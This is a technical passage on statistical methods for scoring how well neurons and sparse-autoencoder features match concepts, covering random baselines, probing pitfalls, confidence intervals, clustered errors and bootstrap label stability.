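A sparse autoencoder is trained to find new directions, so comparing its features with a random rotation isn't enough. It might find features that match concepts in any network, trained or not. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the activations of five versions of each model:

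- the ordinary trained model
- the model with random weights of the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control with trained weights, in which random noise replaced the embedding of every token each time it occurred.

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write an explanation of what activated each one. Llama then read texts with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activate the feature. The researchers summarised these judgements with an AUROC. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance.

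The control's low score shows that the procedure doesn't give everything a high score. In the randomised models, a word still has the same embedding wherever it appears, but in the control it doesn't. Consistent word embeddings are therefore enough to produce a high score, without any learning.

In the examples from randomised models, one feature responds to "trainers", another to "papers" and another to "Stark", whether in Starkville or Tony Stark. If someone scored the "trainers" feature against a label for that word, the score could be high and correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had learned a concept.

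Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If p(t) is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) × log₂ p(t)

A feature that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but not in the randomised ones. High entropy alone doesn't indicate a meaningful feature, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and good explanations, and these can't be identified from an AUROC averaged over all features.

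Some experiments have found clear differences between trained and random models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained ones. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanation scores distinguished trained from random single-layer models, and Heap and colleagues found lower scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more structure about chess from a trained network than from a random one. A useful chess concept such as a fork isn't tied to any one input symbol, so features tied to single symbols would help less.

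A later baseline randomises the autoencoder instead of the language model. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction for reconstructing the layer's activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed one or the other at random values, or required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a trained language model.

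| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing specific facts in the output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small gaps show that these measures can't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. But the baselines are less random than their names suggest. The "soft-frozen" decoder can still learn a lot, because a direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and reach √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when to activate each feature. Neuron–concept scores depend only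 on activations, so the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for them.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mainly recovered the most common features, so an autoencoder can have a good average score and still miss nearly every rare concept.

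### Information that the network doesn't use

Suppose the dog neuron scores higher than every null model, but all its connections to the next layer have a weight of zero. Its IoU is still 0.25, but it has no effect on what the network does. None of the comparisons above would reveal this, because they all measure the information present in the neuron.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, examined the difference between presence and use in multilingual BERT. They looked for neurons related to grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. With nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers, they had 156 combinations to test, since not every attribute applies to every language. For each combination, they ranked the layer's 768 neurons in three ways:

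- Linear trains a linear probe to predict the attribute and ranks neurons by the size of their weights.
- Gaussian trains a probe that assumes normally distributed activations, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves its performance.
- Probeless uses no probe. It computes each neuron's average activation for every value of the attribute, such as past and present, and ranks neurons by the differences between these averages.

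Earlier studies judged a ranking by giving its top neurons to the probe that produced it and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov show that this measure mixes the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They paired both probes with all three rankings, the same rankings reversed, and a random order. In almost half of the 156 combinations, the proper rankings beat the random order and the reversed rankings did worse than it, as expected. In the others, one probe could do better with random or reversed rankings than the other did with its own best neurons.

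The Gaussian probe sometimes outperformed the linear one, partly because it memorised words. The researchers detected this with a control task, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The Gaussian probe had lower selectivity than the linear one once it had enough neurons. Ordinary shuffling could miss this memorisation, because if each occurrence of a word gets a separate random label, the probe has no consistent label to memorise.

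In other combinations, the Gaussian probe failed because the activations were far from normally distributed, and its accuracy could fall below that of always guessing the most common value. A fair comparison of rankings has to use the same probe for all of them. Even then, which ranking is better can depend on the number of neurons used. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it used only a few neurons, but worse when it used many.

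To test for use, Antverg and Belinkov changed the activations and observed the words that BERT predicted. Setting neurons to zero had little effect. In most combinations they could remove about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing errors. They then tried shifting the neurons from one value of the attribute towards another:

new activation = old activation + α × (average for the new value − average for the old value)

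The factor α declined to zero down the ranking, starting from 8 for the top-ranked neuron in the main results. A successful change keeps the word's dictionary form but alters the attribute, for example turning "makes" into "made". The table gives the share of predictions that changed in this way in layer 12, at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping. The number of neurons shifted is in brackets.

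| Ranking | English tense | Spanish number | Spanish gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 51% (60) | 23% (150) | 26% (130) |
| Gaussian | 41% (120) | 16% (140) | 16% (110) |
| Probeless | 46% (30) | 40% (80) | 35% (60) |

Probeless usually did worse than the other rankings on probe accuracy, but here it usually did better and needed fewer neurons. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a neuron encodes and the information the model uses overlap but aren't the same. The neurons that Probeless picks aren't specific to one attribute. When the researchers shifted 50 of them for Spanish gender in layer 2, 49% of predictions became wrong, but only 37% were the intended change of gender.

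Part of Probeless's advantage may come from the test itself. The test shifts each neuron's activation in proportion to the difference between two averages, and Probeless picks the neurons with the largest differences. The total shift is therefore larger for Probeless than for another ranking with the same number of neurons. Shifts of up to eight times the difference may also push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. The experiment shows that changing these neurons can change the attribute, but not that the model relies on them in normal operation.

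A network may use a neuron even if setting that neuron to zero doesn't change the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which two neurons, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, because B still carries the input. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. A researcher who only removes neurons one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters, although removing both would fix the output at 0.

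## How should a confidence interval for one score be computed?

A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the population score. It shows how precisely a sample measures that score, which a null model does not, since a null model only gives the score to expect without any correspondence. For the dog neuron's IoU of 0.25, the 95% interval is about 0.20 to 0.31, provided that the researcher chose the neuron, concept and threshold in advance and that the photographs are independent.

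### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the method, not any single interval. Suppose many researchers each draw 10,000 photographs at random from the same source and compute an interval for the dog neuron's IoU. If the method works, about 95% of their intervals will contain the population IoU. The share of intervals that actually contain it is the method's coverage. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that coverage is meaningful only for a series of intervals.

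Saying "there is a 95% probability that the population IoU is between 0.20 and 0.31" requires a Bayesian credible interval rather than a confidence interval. In *Position*, a paper on testing language models, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note that people often read confidence intervals this way. A credible interval combines the data with a prior, a distribution of values considered plausible beforehand. When the sample is large and the prior is vague, the two intervals usually have similar limits.

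A confidence interval also depends on which population the sample is meant to represent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a language-model test as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions, and photographs can be treated the same way. A researcher who only wants to describe her 10,000 photographs needs no interval, because the IoU on those is exactly 0.25. The interval estimates the IoU across all photographs from the same source. If that source has no photographs taken at night, the interval doesn't apply to night photographs, however large the sample.

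### Precision, recall and IoU

Precision and recall are proportions, so any confidence interval for a proportion can be used for them. The simplest 95% interval is the sample proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the sample proportion. This interval is unreliable when the proportion is close to 0 or 1. If a rare concept appears in five photographs and the neuron is active on all five, recall is 1, the standard error is 0, and the interval runs from 1 to 1.

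Wilson's interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from the population value instead. With a sample proportion s from n observations, it contains every population value p for which

|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Solving for p gives the two limits:

(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For five out of five, the interval is 0.57 to 1, which is a more sensible range after five observations.

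IoU is a proportion of the union, not of all the photographs. A photograph in the union belongs to the overlap with a probability equal to the population IoU. If the photographs are independent and the threshold is a fixed raw activation, the 60 overlapping photographs can be treated as 60 successes in 240 trials. The formula that converts IoU into F1 also converts the confidence limits, so F1 doesn't need a separate method.

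| Score | Counts | Value | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60 of 200 | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Recall | 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| IoU | 60 of 240 | 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| F1 | from IoU | 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.47 |

If the researcher instead resets the threshold to the top 2% of each sample, the number of active photographs no longer varies and the calculation is only approximate.

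Two simulation studies support Wilson's interval for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues simulated test results with known accuracies, for tests of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, described below, also had too little coverage, while Wilson's came close to the intended coverage even for small tests. André and colleagues simulated samples based on 19 real models for each of 12 medical classification tasks. With ten cases, Wilson's interval for accuracy had a median coverage near 95%, compared with 91% for the most common bootstrap. The difference was negligible above about 25 cases.

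The studies probably disagree about the sample size at which Wilson's advantage disappears because Bowyer and colleagues included true accuracies close to 0 and 1, where the simple interval performs worst. Neuron scores are often close to 0, so Wilson's interval is the safer default. Also, the relevant sample size is the 240, 200 or 100 in the table, and for a rare concept it can be below 25 even in a dataset of 10,000.

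Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for F1, which also works for IoU. It adds 1 to each of the four counts in the two-by-two table, draws thousands of sets of four probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those values as its parameters, and computes the score for each set. For the dog neuron's IoU, the middle 95% of the scores runs from 0.20 to 0.31, the same as Wilson's interval to two decimals.

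None of these intervals applies directly to a sample with unequal weights. In the earlier example, the researcher found 60 dogs among the 200 active photographs and 4 in a sample of 1,000 inactive ones, and estimated recall as 60 / 99. Putting 60 out of 99 into Wilson's formula gives 0.51 to 0.70, which is too narrow. A Wilson interval for 4 out of 1,000 corresponds to between 15 and 100 missed dogs, so recall could be from 0.37 to 0.80, before allowing for uncertainty about the active photographs.

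### AUROC

The 990,000 pairs that determine the dog neuron's AUROC aren't independent, since each dog photograph appears in 9,900 of them. DeLong's method allows for this by working with photographs instead of pairs:

1. For each dog photograph, calculate V, the share of dogless photographs with a lower activation.
2. For each dogless photograph, calculate W, the share of dog photographs with a higher activation.
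3. Count ties as half in both steps.
4. Combine the variances of V and W over the n₁ dog photographs and n₀ dogless ones:

standard error = √(variance of V / n₁ + variance of W / n₀)

The interval is the AUROC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that the normal approximation is justified because AUROC is a rescaled Mann–Whitney statistic.

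Suppose the neuron outputs 1 on its 200 active photographs and 0 on the rest. With half credit for ties, its AUROC is 0.793. V is 0.993 for the 60 active dog photographs and 0.493 for the 40 inactive ones, and W is 0.30 for the 140 active dogless photographs and 0.80 for the rest. The first term under the square root is 0.000606 and the second is 0.0000004, so the standard error is 0.025 and the interval is 0.74 to 0.84. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 100 dog photographs. Doubling their number would shrink the interval by about 30%, while doubling the 9,900 dogless photographs would barely change it.

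According to *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, DeLong's method requires the model to be fixed and the test cases to be drawn randomly and independently from the population. It measures how AUROC varies across test samples, not across retrainings of the network.

The method shares a weakness with the simple interval for a proportion. Its interval has zero width if every dog photograph outranks every dogless one, because all values of V and W are then 1. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) reports that many methods perform poorly when AUROC is high or the sample is small, and proposes a simpler interval that treats AUROC as a single proportion. For samples with unequal weights, *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (2026) builds intervals from a weighted AUROC by repeatedly leaving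 out or resampling parts of the data.

### Correlation

The textbook interval for a correlation r uses Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

The researcher adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, then converts both limits back to correlations. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* derives the formula for two variables with a bivariate normal distribution. Neuron activations and concept labels don't meet this assumption, because labels of 0 and 1 can't be normally distributed and sparse activations are far from normal.

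For the dog neuron's binarised correlation of 0.42, Fisher's method gives an interval of 0.40 to 0.43. This is far too narrow. A standard error that doesn't assume normality is

√(mean of (xy − r(x² + y²)/2)² / n)

where x and y are a photograph's activation and label after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In the example this is 0.036, more than four times what Fisher's method implies, and the interval is 0.35 to 0.49. With a standard error that large, Fisher's "95%" interval would contain the population correlation only about 35% of the time.

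This happens because the 60 active dog photographs, only 0.6% of the dataset, account for 71% of the variance in the formula. Fisher's method treats the correlation as if all 10,000 photographs contributed about equally. A few extreme values in the raw activations can make the problem worse.

The bootstrap is usually a better choice. *Estimation of Correlation Confidence Intervals Via the Bootstrap* (DelosReyes and Padilla, 2021) found that it performed acceptably if one variable was normally distributed or the sample had more than 200 observations. That rule of thumb doesn't apply to rare concepts. If 1% of photographs show a dog, a sample of 200 includes two dog photographs on average, and 13% of such samples include none, which leaves the correlation undefined. Another option is a formula that adjusts for skewness and heavy tails. College of Charleston's *Code and Materials* provides R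 code for it.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap works for any score, including AUPRC and mean activation difference. It uses the sample as a stand-in for the population:

1. Draw 10,000 photographs from the 10,000 at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each photograph keeps its own activation and label.
2. Compute the score on this resample.
3. Repeat both steps about 10,000 times.
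4. Sort the scores and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits.

*Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2023) uses these percentiles for average scores over a test set. The resampling should imitate how the data were collected. If a dataset has 50 photographs per class by design, the researcher should resample within each class. If she would reset the threshold for each new sample, she should reset it for each resample.

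André and colleagues compared three ways of turning the resampled scores into an interval. The percentile method above was the most reliable overall. The "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the percentiles around the original score, usually had the worst coverage. BCa, which corrects for bias and skewness, did better than the percentile method for AUROC and F1 in small samples but failed badly for medians. The exception was AUPRC averaged over several classes, where the percentile and BCa intervals needed unusually large samples and the basic version did better. A single bootstrap took at most about 20 seconds in their study, so computing time is rarely a reason to leave out the interval.

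The bootstrap's main weakness is that its resamples can't include anything missing from the original sample. In the example of a rare concept, the neuron is active on all five photographs that show it, so recall is 1 in every resample that contains at least one of them. The bootstrap interval again runs from 1 to 1, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.57 to 1. If only two photographs show the concept, about 13% of resamples contain neither. According to SciPy's documentation for `PearsonRResult.confidence_interval`, which computes correlation intervals, such degenerate resamples can leave the limits undefined. Rare extreme activations cause a similar problem. If one photograph in 10,000 produces a huge activation, 37% of samples of 10,000 photographs won't contain one, and resampling can't add it.

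André and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. With 50 test cases, all the serious failures of the percentile bootstrap for accuracy, and 18 of the 23 failures for balanced accuracy, occurred in datasets with unequal classes. A researcher with few positive examples should therefore use Wilson's interval where it applies and collect more positives where it doesn't.

### An interval that holds for 1,198 concepts at once

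Yan and colleagues take a more cautious approach, with bounds that hold for any sample size. Their starting point for accuracy is Hoeffding's inequality. For a proportion of n independent observations, the probability that the sample value differs from the population value by at least r is at most 2e^(−2nr²). Setting this probability to δ and solving for r gives

r = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With the union of 240 as n, r is √(3.69 / 480) = 0.09, so the interval for IoU is 0.16 to 0.34. It is about 1.6 times as wide as the Wilson interval because it allows for the most variable data possible. For averages of per-image overlap scores, André and colleagues found that Hoeffding intervals were typically over three times as wide as ordinary ones. Such scores vary much less than outcomes of 0 or 1, but Hoeffding's inequality does not account for their lower variance.

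Yan and colleagues call r the convergence rate because it describes how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. They apply the formula to precision, recall and IoU by changing n. For AUROC, they use a related bound that also depends on the prevalence ρ. The table shows their rates for the dog neuron.

| Score | Replaces 2n in the formula | Error bound, one concept | Error bound, 1,198 concepts |
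|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 × 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| IoU | 2 × 240 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Precision | 2 × 200 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Recall | 2 × 100 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| AUROC | 2 × ρ(1 − ρ) × 10,000 = 198 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The paper's published table of rates contains a mistake. Its caption defines the quantities in the denominators as fractions of the dataset, but the formulas require counts, which the derivation in the paper's appendix uses. With fractions, the union would be 0.024 instead of 240, and the error bound for IoU would be 8.8, which is meaningless for a score between 0 and 1.

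The last column comes from their Theorem 3.1, which extends the bound from one concept to a whole list. The number 1,198 is their count of the concepts in Broden (Bau and colleagues count 1,197). The argument for IoU has three steps:

1. Allow each concept's sample score to miss its population score by more than r with a probability of at most 0.05 / 1,198, instead of 0.05.
2. The probability that at least one of the 1,198 scores misses can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 0.05.
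3. Put the smaller probability into the formula:

r = √(ln(2 × 1,198 / 0.05) / (2 × 240)) = √(10.78 / 480) = 0.15

This is the Bonferroni correction applied to intervals. The bound of 0.15 is for a concept with a union of 240 photographs, and other concepts have their own bounds. Since the neuron is active on 200 photographs, every union contains at least 200, and no bound for IoU exceeds 0.16.

Because the intervals hold for all the concepts at once, they also hold for whichever one scored highest. If the researcher found "dog" by searching the whole list on the same 10,000 photographs, she can report an IoU of 0.25 with an interval of 0.10 to 0.40. The ordinary interval of 0.20 to 0.31 would be too narrow unless she scored "dog" on held-out photographs.

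The width grows slowly with the number of concepts. The bound is 0.17 for a list of 20,000 words, which Yan and colleagues also use, and 0.19 for all pairs of 512 neurons and 1,198 concepts. The same argument works with narrower intervals. Wilson's formula with an error probability of 0.05 / 1,198 gives an interval of about 0.15 to 0.38, although the normal approximation is less accurate that far into the tails. One can also bootstrap all the scores together, which can use the correlations between them. *Combining Stochastic Tendency and Distribution Overlap* (2023) constructs simultaneous intervals this way for two measures of how the distributions of two groups differ.

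Yan and colleagues tested how fast each score converges, using a simulated neuron that was active on 5% of inputs. At each sample size, they drew 1,000 random datasets and recorded the 95th percentile of the error.

| | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5% | 0.1% |
| Population recall | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Population precision | 0.60 | 0.018 |
| Population IoU | 0.43 | 0.018 |
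| Smallest errors | Accuracy, then AUROC | Accuracy |
| Other scores | IoU, precision and recall similar | AUROC and recall much worse than precision and IoU |

These standard errors are absolute, so they aren't a good enough reason to switch from AUROC to another score when a concept is rare. The rare concept's IoU is so close to zero that its absolute errors can't be large. With 10,000 inputs, its IoU of 0.018 has a standard error of 0.006, which is a third of its value. Recall has a standard error of 0.095, but that is only about a tenth of its value of 0.90. Accuracy has the smallest errors in both settings but is still a poor measure of correspondence.

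Yan and colleagues found no simple formula for how fast the error shrinks with sample size for scores such as AUPRC and correlation, but in simulations most errors still shrank in proportion to 1/√n. AUROC estimates were much more accurate for the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier than for simulated neurons. They suggest that this is because output neurons separate their classes especially well. DeLong's formula also gives a small error in this case, since V and W hardly vary when AUROC is close to 1. A bound that depends only on prevalence and sample size can't account for how well a neuron separates the classes.

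### Pixels and tokens are not independent

All the formulas so far assume independent observations, but neighbouring pixels usually show the same object, and tokens in one document share a topic and often repeat the same words. Suppose a pixel-level IoU of 0.25 comes from a union of 240,000 pixels. Wilson's formula would give an interval of about ±0.002. But if the pixels come from 240 photographs with 1,000 each, and each photograph's pixels are either all in the overlap or all outside it, there are only 240 independent observations and the interval is about ±0.05. Enlarging the activation map to match the label mask also increases the pixel count without adding information.

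Miller gives a standard error for data in groups, or clusters. It adds the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of observations in the same cluster:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (score of i − mean) × (score of j − mean)

The sum covers all ordered pairs i, j from the same cluster. Suppose there are n observations in clusters of m, and two observations from the same cluster have a correlation of ρ. There are n(m − 1) such pairs, and each product averages ρ times the variance. The formula then becomes

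clustered SE² = ordinary SE² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Dividing n by the last factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. For 100 documents of 100 tokens with a correlation of 0.1,

effective sample size = 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 10,000 / 10.9 ≈ 917

The correct interval is therefore 3.3 times as wide as one that treats the tokens as independent. Longer documents hardly help.

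| Documents | Tokens per document | Total tokens | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 917 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 991 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,263 |

These figures are for an average over all tokens. For precision, only the active tokens count, so m is the number of active tokens per document. The correction is small if a feature is active on one or two tokens in each document, and large if it is active on fifty tokens in a few documents.

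Corrections on real data vary just as much. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors in tests of language models. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large for one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, 1.10 times as large for another, and 1.88 times as large for a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages.

With the bootstrap, the researcher should resample whole photographs or documents, keeping each one's pixels or tokens together. She doesn't need to know ρ. For the IoU of Network Dissection, she divides the total overlap across the resampled images by their total union, just as for the original score. Resampling individual pixels would make the scores vary too little from one resample to the next. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) explains that the coverage of a bootstrap interval depends on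 getting that variance right. For averages over items, the Python library *evalci* (2026) computes clustered intervals from a table of individual results.

Clustered methods also need enough clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals based on the normal approximation were still unreliable for small datasets, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every size. Resampling alone therefore can't produce a trustworthy interval from ten long documents.

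Several ratings of one photograph are another kind of cluster. If three people label each of the 10,000 photographs, the 30,000 ratings still come from only 10,000 photographs. Extra ratings reduce the noise in the labels, but not the uncertainty from having sampled these photographs rather than others. The researcher should average the ratings for each photograph before computing the interval.

### What can follow a plus-or-minus sign

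Papers on neurons often report an average over many neurons followed by "±" and a number. That number is frequently the standard deviation across neurons, which describes how much neurons differ and says nothing about the precision of any neuron's score. Suppose 512 neurons have an average IoU of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Someone could write any of the following:

- 0.10 ± 0.08, with the standard deviation across neurons. More photographs would measure it more precisely but wouldn't shrink it towards zero.
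- 0.10 ± 0.004, with the standard error of the average, 0.08 / √512. This treats the neurons as independent draws from a larger population of neurons.
- 0.10 ± the standard error from resampling photographs and recomputing the average over the same 512 neurons each time. This shrinks as the number of photographs grows.

The dog neuron's standard error is 0.028. According to the conference checklist attached to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), researchers should state which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as the negative values in an IoU of 0.05 ± 0.08.

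Some averages have no error bars, such as La Rosa and Gilpin's IoUs of 0.219 with human masks and 0.212 with a segmentation model's masks. We can't tell from these averages alone whether another set of photographs would reverse their order. Since both averages come from the same neurons and photographs, the best check is to resample the photographs repeatedly, recompute both averages each time, and build a confidence interval for the difference.

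Miller recommends such paired comparisons because the errors partly cancel. If two scores each have a standard error of 0.028 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.028. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.040.

A confidence interval covers only the sampling of inputs. For the dog neuron, other choices can change the IoU by more than the interval's width:

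| What changes | IoU in the running example |
|---|---|
| Another 10,000 photographs from the same source | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Threshold, from the top 0.5% to the top 5% | 0.30 to 0.15 |
| Prevalence of dogs, from 0.1% to 50% | 0.04 to 0.59 |

The last two ranges aren't confidence intervals, because nobody draws thresholds or datasets at random. Researchers should report the separate values instead of merging them into a wider interval. *PaintBench* (2026), an image-editing test, makes a similar distinction for its average IoUs. Its intervals describe how much an average would change with other problems from the same tasks, but not with other tasks.

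Training seeds are different because they are random. As with randomised networks, the researcher can't follow one neuron across networks, but she can report the highest IoU for "dog" in each network. Those values show how reliably training produces a dog neuron, while the interval of 0.20 to 0.31 describes one neuron in one network.

### What to report beside every score

A reader needs the following to interpret a neuron–concept score:

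- the definition of the score, including which way round the paper uses precision and recall
- the four counts from the two-by-two table, from which readers can calculate any thresholded score
- the activation threshold as a raw value, the share of inputs above it, and how the researcher chose it
- the source of the inputs and labels, and the prevalence of the concept
- the number of photographs or documents, next to the number of pixels or tokens
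- the confidence interval, its level, the method, and the unit of resampling if there was any
- the number of neurons, concepts and thresholds searched, and whether the score comes from held-out data
- the score expected under a relevant null model
- the meaning of any number after a plus-or-minus sign.

For the running example, supposing that the neuron's threshold is a raw activation of 4.1, one sentence can hold most of this:

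"We fixed the neuron, the concept (dog) and the activation threshold (4.1) in advance. In 10,000 independently sampled photographs, human labellers found 100 with a dog. The neuron's activation exceeded the threshold on 200 photographs, including 60 of those with a dog. The union is therefore 240 photographs, and the IoU is 60/240 = 0.25 (95% Wilson interval 0.20 to 0.31). The expected IoU with shuffled labels is 0.007."

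## How certain is the choice of label?

The choice of label can be uncertain even when a neuron's score is precise. Suppose the dog neuron has an IoU of 0.25 for "dog" and 0.24 for "leash". Another 10,000 photographs could easily put "leash" ahead, and a method that reports only the highest-scoring label would label the neuron "leash". The confidence interval for "dog", 0.20 to 0.31, doesn't show how often this would happen.

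### Comparing two labels on the same photographs

Leashes appear in 90 of the 10,000 photographs, 80 of which also show a dog.

| | Dog and leash | Dog only | Leash only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 50 | 10 | 6 | 134 |
| Neuron inactive | 30 | 10 | 4 | 9,756 |

The IoU for "leash" is 56 / 234 = 0.24, with a Wilson interval of 0.19 to 0.30. This interval is nearly the same as the one for "dog", but comparing the intervals is a poor test because the two scores share most of their errors. For example, a sample with unusually many active photographs that show neither a dog nor a leash lowers both IoUs. The researcher should instead bootstrap the difference. The procedure is the same as for one score, except that she computes both IoUs on each resample and records their difference.

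*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read bar charts, also bootstraps paired differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains the gain through the covariance of the two scores:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The errors in the two IoUs have a correlation of 0.81 here, so the standard error of the difference between them is 0.017. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.039. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 30 photographs that have one label without the other.

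The next table adds a third label, "dog's tail", which applies to 70 of the 100 dog photographs. The neuron is active on 45 of those 70. The intervals use a normal approximation and should be close to bootstrap intervals here.

| Rival label | IoU | "Dog" minus rival | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leash | 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.09 |
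| dog's tail | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.13 |

The paired interval shows that "dog" fits better than "dog's tail", even though the Wilson intervals for the two labels overlap (0.20 to 0.31 and 0.15 to 0.26). The choice between "dog" and "leash" remains uncertain. "Leash" would have a higher IoU than "dog" in about 27% of resamples, compared with about 0.1% for "dog's tail".

What to resample depends on the question. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compares methods for explaining sparse-autoencoder features across many features, so it resamples features. On one measure, its own method scored 76.0 and the baseline 69.3, a difference of 6.7 with an interval of 0.7 to 12.7. Miller recommends publishing such differences with their standard errors and the correlation between the scores.

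The same principle applies when the score is a correlation. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* calls testing each correlation separately and comparing the outcomes "malpractice", and recommends testing the difference between the correlations. The R package *cocor* does this for two correlations that share a variable, here the neuron's activation. For sparse activations, the bootstrap is again safer.

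### Letting resamples vote

A paired comparison needs two labels to compare, but a search may have a thousand candidates. Yan and colleagues propose a method called Bootstrap Explanation, which repeats the whole search on each resample:

1. Draw K datasets from the probing dataset with replacement, each as large as the original.
2. Run the labelling method on each one and record the label it chooses. Each choice is one vote.
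3. Count the votes for each label and sort the labels from most votes to fewest.
4. Add labels to a set in that order until the set holds at least t votes.

The result is a concept prediction set. Yan and colleagues use K = 100 resamples and t = 95. If "dog", "leash" and "dog's tail" were the only serious candidates for the dog neuron, "dog" would get about 73 votes and "leash" about 27, so the set would contain both. The share of votes for "dog" has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which more resamples would reduce.

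Yan and colleagues tested two labelling methods, Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, on three image networks. CLIP-Dissect replaces human labels with the output of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The table gives the average share of votes for the top label and the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the votes, rather than the 95% used above.

| Network | Top label, Network Dissection | Top label, CLIP-Dissect | Labels for 90%, Network Dissection | Labels for 90%, CLIP-Dissect |
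|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

Network Dissection was more stable on two networks and much less stable on the third, so neither method is more stable in general. On ConvNeXt-Base, a label from a single run of Network Dissection is not very informative, since the most popular label typically gets only about a quarter of the votes. ViT-B/16 divides images into patches and has no ordinary activation maps, so the researchers had to build maps from the patches. The 91.3% therefore applies to an adapted version of Network Dissection.

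Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection was more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses the location of the concept in the image. The candidate labels may also matter. CLIP-Dissect's labels included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", and votes can split among more labels when the vocabulary has many loosely related words.

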